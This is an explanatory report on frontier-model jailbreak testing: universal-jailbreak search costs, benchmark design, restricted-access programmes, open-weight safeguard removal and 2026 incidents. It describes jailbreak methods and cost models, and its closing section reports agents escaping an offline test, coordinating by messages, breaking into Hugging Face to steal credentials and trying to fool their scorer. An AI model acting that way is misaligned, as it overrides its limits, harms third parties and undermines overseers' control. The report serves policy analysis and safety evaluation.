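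The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, an attacker picking at random would need about 16 tries on average to break Grok. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

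The researchers also sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

### How much a jailbreak cost

The researchers calculated the average costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing the amount they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

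A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. The calculation is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

To save attempts, an attacker can try each candidate combination of techniques on eight requests and continue only if at least four succeed. Candidates that pass are tried on 95 more requests to confirm that they are reliable. The total of 103 is enough to tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with modest error rates. If one candidate in ten passes the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, instead of 103. At 10 cents an attempt and one working candidate in 50, finding a jailbreak would cost about $88. The full calculation gives a higher cost if the successful candidates are minor variations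 on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

| Model | Average spent per jailbreak found | Attacker who checks candidates quickly first | Attacker who tests every candidate in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
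| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four domains and leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

All three methods rank the models in the same order, but the dollar amounts differ greatly. If a regulator required a jailbreak to cost at least $1,000, Gemini would fail assuming a thrifty attacker and pass assuming a wasteful one. The method can also change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of the four for the thrifty attacker, at $206.

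The amounts cover only the fees for using the model, not wages or replacement accounts, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues therefore use them to compare models rather than to estimate what a particular attacker would pay.

### What it means that two models held

Fable 5 and Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 combinations of common techniques reached the 75% mark in any domain. A combination that worked on 70% of the chemical weapons requests would not have counted. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models but were too expensive to run on this scale. The result is therefore compatible with UK AISI's finding that specialists who could adapt their attacks broke Sol in every round of testing.

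The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. An attacker would then have to try more than 330 candidates on average. The minimum therefore depends on how many candidates the testers try. If they had tried ten times as many at the same price each and still found nothing, it would have risen to about $142,000, even though the models were no safer. A regulator that wanted proof of a higher cost would have to pay for more testing.

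An automated grader decided which answers counted as successes. FAR.AI's staff checked it on 600 answers and found that it wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the harmless cases and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses are probably not random, since a clear answer is easier to recognise, and the researchers did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are less certain than the rest.

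Grading errors are unlikely to explain the strong results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rechecked the disputed ones, and found no successful jailbreak.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed requirement called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0. Under the standard, developers should have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in the test can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers of defence, including monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations.

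Requiring models to resist a defined set of common attacks is more practical than requiring unbreakable safeguards. Two companies' models already withstood these attacks in the test, using publicly documented kinds of defence, so other developers can't easily argue that the requirement is impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require this resistance when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

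FAR.AI doesn't claim that a model is secure if it meets the standard. A regulator learns more from a failure than from a pass, because a failure shows that an attacker can use familiar techniques that competitors already block. Words in the standard such as "reasonable" and "reliably" are also open to dispute. The standard is based on what leading developers already do, so it could be too low if all of them neglected the same danger.

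### Gray Swan's results for newer models

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip company Nvidia. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions in its Arena, where participants try to break models without being told which models they are attacking. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the contest's October relaunch.

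The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists these results for three models it added in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The gap between Google's and OpenAI's models is much smaller in Gray Swan's test than in FAR.AI's. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the tests also measure different things. Gray Swan counts individual successes, while FAR.AI looks for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most requests, so a model could give forbidden help in 3% of attempts and still have no universal jailbreak.

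At a 2.9% chance of success per try, an attacker has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.971^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra. This assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that OpenAI doesn't ban the attacker first. A weapons project would also need far more than one success.

Gray Swan's competition figures cast doubt on the assumption that all attackers are equally likely to succeed. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 people broke any model. A skilled attacker may need far fewer than 100 tries, while others may fail after thousands.

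Measuring repeated attempts directly would be better. According to the news site iAfrica, which summarised TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. For prompt injection, the tracker reports how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. A release rule could require a similar figure for weapons, based on the number of attempts a determined person would make before being caught.

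### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, tested 15 models from five companies with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.74% for single messages to 24.68% for conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate of all in conversations, about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). If the limit on attack success were 10%, GPT-5.4 would pass the single-message test and fail the conversation test.

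A model's settings also affect how well it resists jailbreaks. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of jailbreaks in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. A pass mark would have to apply to each version customers can use, because a developer could otherwise submit the safest settings for testing and sell the model with different ones.

Another approach measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares the share of safe answers before and after testers apply known jailbreaks, and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". This separates weakness to jailbreaks from a general willingness to answer harmful requests. The gap would be a poor pass mark by itself, because a model that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% has a smaller gap than one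 that falls from 99% to 90%, even though it is much less safe.

If a test uses only harmful requests, a developer can also do well on it by blocking too much. In FAR.AI's tests without jailbreaks, Anthropic's system rejected every request to Fable 5 before the model began to answer. The leaderboard doesn't show how many harmless requests the system would have rejected. Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates AI training data, addresses this in its *Fortress* benchmark by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. A regulator could set limits on both how many harmful requests a system answers and how many harmless ones it rejects.

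### The stopped model held while others broke cheaply

Fable 5 was one of two models that withstood FAR.AI's jailbreak test in July, a month after the US government forced it off the market. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed on sale, although each could be jailbroken for under $300. The security company F5 used a different method in August and got a similar ranking, with Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). If the government wanted to stop people from getting dangerous help by jailbreaking models, it acted against one of the models that resisted jailbreaks best.

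FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic added the classifier that helped end the suspension, so the result doesn't prove that the June version would have withstood the same tests. But the classifier targeted a cyber technique, so it probably doesn't explain why the model also resisted requests about chemical and nuclear weapons. The leaderboard probably wouldn't have reflected the Amazon finding in any case, because a request to repair code isn't openly harmful and the technique didn't unlock a whole domain.

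An official could reply that a stronger model needs stronger safeguards. One had already told Axios in June that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Timm and colleagues cite research that supports part of this argument. Jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less capable, but this effect disappears as models improve, so an attacker who jailbreaks a very capable model can use most of its capabilities.

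Whether the reply justifies treating the models differently depends on how many people each model's safeguards stop and how much the model helps the rest. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a cyberattack. A strong model's safeguards stop 99% of them, but the other ten jailbreak it, which raises each one's chance of success by 50 percentage points. The model adds five successful attacks on average. A weaker model raises the chance by only one point, but its safeguards stop just 10% of the people, so it adds nine. If it raised the chance by only half a point, it would add 4.5, and the official would be right to worry more about the strong model.

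The experiment Mowshowitz proposed for Fable 5 could help show which case is closer to reality, if testers also jailbroke the rival models. They would also need to estimate how many attackers give up when a jailbreak becomes more expensive. FAR.AI's test didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

The reply also doesn't explain why a bypass that got Fable 5 to repair code was more urgent than the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found on Grok and Gemini. The Mythos bar concerned hacking, but those jailbreaks worked for chemical, nuclear and explosives requests, so an official would need a separate argument. Outsiders can't check what bar the government applies, because the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

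### How a fixed test wears out

If a company must pass a test to sell its model, it has a strong reason to train against that test. FAR.AI gave each company the full findings before publication so that the company could correct errors and repair weaknesses. A developer could use those findings to train its classifiers until none of the 67 techniques worked. This would help somewhat, because real attackers use the same techniques. But a perfect score would no longer show how well the model resists attacks its developer hasn't seen.

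FAR.AI's random combinations make the test harder to memorise, but the techniques stay the same until FAR.AI revises the list. A fixed set of prompts is easier to learn. Scale AI once ranked models on 1,000 such prompts, and its *Adversarial Robustness* page has marked that leaderboard as deprecated since January 2025. The company's newer Fortress ranking includes private prompts, and Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark questions private.

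Private prompts can reveal whether a developer has trained on the public ones. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on public prompts but 8% of the time on private prompts of similar difficulty, the public result probably understates the model's vulnerability. But a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the testers send and could learn to recognise them. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking whether the prompts are fair and whether the grader scored the answers correctly. A regulator could let a few independent reviewers inspect the prompts and replace some of them after each round.

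Replacing a test's questions makes results harder to compare across years, because a 3% success rate on this year's attacks may represent better protection than 3% on last year's. Testers can correct for this by running the new attacks on older models, if those models are still available. A passing result also needs an expiry date. If attackers invent a better technique, a model that passed in July may be easy to break in December, even though its developer has changed nothing.

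### Who pays the testers

Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also does business with companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings that are "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". According to the company's *Latest News*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform, and investors including Samsung Next and Snowflake Ventures have put in $40 million. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, is on OpenAI's board.

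These ties don't show that Gray Swan favours anyone. Nvidia helped develop most of Gray Swan's benchmarks, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November competition and did worst on prompt injection. But OpenAI's models do well in several of the rankings, and readers can't rule out bias from the scores alone. Gray Swan publishes its results, and another team with no commercial ties to OpenAI could check them by running the private questions itself.

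FAR.AI is a non-profit, though it also tests models for several developers before release. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*. The announcement doesn't name FAR.AI's funders. A regulator that relies on the leaderboard should ask who funds FAR.AI and which developers pay for private tests.

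Testers also depend on developers for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an expert who said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The expert blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. FAR.AI avoided this dependence by using the same paid services as ordinary customers, but could therefore test only models already on sale. A test that decides whether a model may be released has to happen earlier, when outsiders can get access only if the developer allows it or a law requires it.

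## GPT-6 Astra and open-weight models, where the form of release changes what the test is worth

How much officials can learn from a jailbreak test depends on how the developer releases the model. FAR.AI tested models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Such a test is most useful when every user has to go through those safeguards. But OpenAI gives some vetted users a version of GPT-6 Astra with fewer safeguards than the public version, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any.

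### Four weeks from warning to release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in the then unreleased Astra. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

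OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. The security company Irregular had more mixed results in its tests. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical doesn't specify how well defended a "hardened" system must be, so the rating involves some judgement.

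The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security specialists, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

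### How a restricted-access programme works

Restricted access means giving a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with the general models in July. On 10 August, it split Daybreak, its security access programme, into two tiers and added a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue lifts some of the filters on general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red also gives members the specialised models, which they can use for authorised attacks on systems they are testing.

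A user's access to these versions goes through several stages:

1. **Vetting.** Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity.
2. **Agreement.** Users make legal attestations and accept limits on what they may do with the model, according to Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. This can't stop a dishonest user, but it makes it easier to hold one responsible.
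3. **Account security.** OpenAI said it would require hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reported. A thief then needs a physical device as well as a password. Members who don't turn on the extra security get only the standard version of Astra.
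4. **Logging and monitoring.** OpenAI continues to monitor approved users and to block the most dangerous requests.
5. **Withdrawal.** OpenAI can move an account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. This prevents further help, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing also relies on vetting. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the programme included 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June.

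### The risks that move to trusted users

Restricted access keeps out most of the people who might try to jailbreak a model, but it makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. A thief who takes over a Daybreak account gets the looser version without jailbreaking the public one. An employee of an approved company could also use that version on systems the company has no permission to attack. OpenAI lists both among the threats for Astra.

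These risks grow with the number of users. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose there are 5,000 accounts and each has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. If better security cuts the chance per account to 0.01%, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 39%. With this many users, a developer has to plan for stolen accounts and detect them quickly.

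According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, outsiders in a Discord group reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos by guessing its web address from the company's naming habits and using a contractor's access. Jailbreak tests on Mythos would not have revealed this weakness.

Restricted access also disadvantages defenders outside the programme. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, said that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It does so only for responders whom OpenAI has approved in advance.

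### Why the public version still needs jailbreak resistance

The public and Daybreak Blue versions of Astra use the same underlying model. OpenAI tested how often each completed requests for proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. The public version completed 2.4% and the Blue version 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The model that subscribers use therefore has the ability, and the safeguards restrict its use. Someone who jailbreaks the public version could, without any vetting, get much of what a Daybreak member gets.

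A separately trained model offers more protection. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of especially sensitive requests, compared with 1.5% for the public version of Sol and 2% for Sol with Daybreak Blue. Part of this difference comes from removing refusals, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for security work, and a person who jailbreaks Sol doesn't gain whatever abilities that training added.

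UK AISI later ran GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled on a simulated company network that had strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These amounts would deter very few criminals, so the safeguards have to raise the cost of an attack well above the cost of the computing.

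The simulation was easier than a real attack. It had automated protection but no human defenders, and one Windows security feature was off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

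OpenAI's evidence that Astra's safeguards hold is encouraging but incomplete. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see where the system blocked them, found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to use it. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on the model alone.

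Someone may also be able to misuse Astra without a jailbreak. OpenAI warns that a user can divide an attack into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several conversations, accounts or products. A test that checks for forbidden answers to single requests would miss this. Monitoring may catch it, but only if the company can connect the steps to the same person.

Stronger safeguards also made Astra more likely to block legitimate work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that the protected version refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

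### GPT-6.2 Astra came out with a weaker test result

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, the company gave paying ChatGPT users and developers access to the model but restricted certain high-risk cyber requests.

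The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. It also planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to members separately approved for Daybreak Red. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but says the changes only partly mitigated it.

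Limiting the looser version to fewer people makes it less likely that an approved user will misuse it or lose control of an account. But it doesn't stop subscribers from jailbreaking the public version, so only the change to refusals can make up for the lost resistance there. OpenAI's framework doesn't require each new model to be at least as resistant as the last. If it did, OpenAI would have had to show before release that the change to refusals closed the gap.

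### What users can remove from an open-weight model

Most of a closed model's safeguards are separate from its weights (its parameters), so someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get safeguards like these.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model run by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can refuse or restrict a user | None |
| Safety classifiers | The developer runs them on requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
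| Refusal training | Built into the model | Built in, but the user can train the model to stop refusing |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can look for patterns and close accounts | None |
| Repair after a jailbreak | The developer can update the service for everyone | Old copies stay unrepaired |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible once people have copies |

Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights, and it is often easy to reverse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a cyber task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

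Jailbreak tests are still useful when a developer offers an open-weight model through its own website, since many people won't run the model themselves. But suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model, and the website's safeguards stop 99% of those who try there. If all 1,000 use the website, ten succeed. If 50 of them run the weights without safeguards instead, all 50 succeed, as do about ten of the remaining 950, for a total of about 60. Making the website ten times harder to jailbreak would cut that total only to about 51. The number of people running the weights could also grow quickly, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy.

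Releasing the weights also rules out an emergency pause like the one for Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make people replace the old one. Any test that could block the release therefore has to happen before people can download the model, and has to account for what they might do with it later.

### How far open-weight models are behind

UK AISI estimates that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The newer estimate is based on 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels and on simulated attacks on whole networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes a separate estimate using an index of cyber abilities.

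| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

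UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try hard to get the best performance out of them. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few simulations, which had no active defenders. The results do not cover biology or other fields. They compare open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. UK AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match those advances as quickly as earlier ones.

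In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few days before the planned release of its weights. They disabled the safeguards on the American closed models to compare the models' capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

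The size of the gap depended on the test. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, released about three months earlier, had done so in two of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. But in a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

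How much more a closed model can do than an open-weight one also depends on how fast models improve, not just on the lag in months. Suppose the length of the attacks that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A model seven months behind could then complete attacks only about 30% as long as the best model can. If doubling took a year instead, it could complete attacks about 67% as long.

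### If attackers can soon download something similar

These estimates support an objection to any release gate for closed models. If attackers can download a model with similar abilities within months, a gate may slow them only briefly while depriving defenders of a better tool. Fable 5 was defended on the grounds that weaker models could already repeat what the Amazon researchers had done. This broader objection also applies to a jailbreak that unlocks something new, as long as open-weight models will soon match it.

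A test by the evaluation company Vals gives the objection some support. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, reports that Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. The version of GPT-6 Sol for Daybreak members achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian summary of the same test, says that access limits may work less well than developers hoped.

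But GPT-6 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper alternative to Astra, and OpenAI rates Sol High rather than Critical. The test therefore doesn't show that attackers can download a model close to Astra, whose release worried OpenAI most. DeepSeek also fell further behind in the harder scenario, where a model had to break into one company to reach another. It met 21 of the 31 objectives, compared with 27 for GPT-6 Sol.

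Closed models can also substitute for each other. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its cyber tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, which relays an Ars Technica report. A government could apply the same release condition to every closed model, but that would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

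### What a delay is worth to defenders

A gate can be worthwhile even if it delays attackers by only a few months, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month. About 410 flaws are left for attackers after four months and about 210 after seven, so the extra three months of delay roughly halves the number.

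If UK AISI's lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is only a rough guide, since Astra is another large advance, but organisations that take months to install a patch may have little time.

Project Glasswing provides some evidence that defenders use such a period well. A study summarized by Mediafax compared 13 large American companies that had Mythos with 267 Chinese technology companies that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants, which may have been better at finding flaws anyway, and the study counted disclosed flaws, not repaired ones.

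OpenAI has used restricted models for the same purpose. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI researchers had used the model to develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown, according to BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports, citing TechCrunch, that the project cost $1.2 million and included preparing patches.

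The delay helps only if enough defenders get access. The Vanguard USA also reports that security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. If the limits keep a better tool from a hospital's security team while criminals use a free one, the hospital may be worse off than it would be without them. A developer can reduce this problem by approving defenders quickly, though a larger programme gives attackers more accounts to steal.

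A delay may also help defenders less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better controls on dangerous materials take much longer than a software patch, which companies can release within days. It could still be valuable simply because it postpones a catastrophe. Neither UK AISI's estimate nor Epoch AI's shows how long such a delay would be.

### Whether the gap is widest where the harm is greatest

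An open-weight substitute matters less if it can do only the easier parts of an attack. The Chrome test suggests this was true of Kimi K3, which made some progress on many flaws but never gained control of the target. Requiring the best closed models to resist jailbreaks before release could then keep the most damaging abilities from attackers, even if they had good open-weight models for routine work.

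On UK AISI's short tasks, by contrast, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, including tasks that usually require an expert. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at that level, and the closed models in the comparison came before the advances of April 2026. A wider gap between open-weight and closed models on the hardest tasks is therefore plausible for the newest models, but it would disappear if an open-weight model reached the same level. Testers need to repeat the comparison on the hardest tasks with each major release, because the difference there matters most and an average over many easy tasks can hide it.

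### The case for open-weight release

Open-weight models have benefits that restricted access can't fully replace. Users can adapt them to a particular job and run them without sending data to the developer, which matters to a company examining its own unpatched software. They also don't lose the model when a company changes its product or a government orders a shutdown, as Fable 5's customers did in June. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

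UK AISI estimates that one long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small organisation could test its defences far more often at the lower prices, but attackers get the same saving.

These benefits are a good reason to allow open release of models whose abilities add little to what attackers already have. They are a weaker reason to allow open release of a model like Astra, because defenders can get many of its benefits through a closed service, and the developer can't undo the release if it turns out to be a mistake.

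### Testing ability with the safeguards removed

Jailbreak resistance doesn't suit open-weight models as a release condition, because users can remove the safeguards that the test measures. A condition based on ability could cover these models. Testers would switch off or train away a model's safeguards and measure what it could do. If its abilities fell below a set threshold, the developer could release it in any form. If they were above it, the developer could offer the model only as a closed service, with safeguards that passed a jailbreak test and with restricted access to its most dangerous abilities.

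UK AISI and CAISI already have much of what they would need for the first step, as their comparison of Kimi K3 with American models shows. But a test before open release would have to be more demanding than one for a closed model. Users may later make an open-weight model more capable with extra training or better software around it, so the threshold needs a margin for abilities that the first testers missed. If someone discovers such abilities in a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards.

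The threshold would also have to account for models that are already available. Several leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or British rule might not stop those companies from publishing. Once people can download a model with a certain ability, keeping a similar closed model off the market does much less good. Officials could then raise the threshold, but they would first need to check that the open-weight model matches the closed one on the most harmful tasks.

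## GPT-6.1 Astra and the 2026 incidents that involved no jailbreak

In 2026, several tests of what models can do with their safeguards off caused real harm. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from tests that their developers thought were offline, and broke into other organisations' systems without any user tricking them into it. In September, OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. These events are the best reason to rank jailbreak resistance below other questions about a model, because the models' own behaviour caused the problems.

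### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that can run code and use other tools. OpenAI intended each agent to work offline and alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead reached the internet, left messages for one another and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

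Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without the classifiers that protect the public version.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. By their count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how it worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but according to OpenAI it did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

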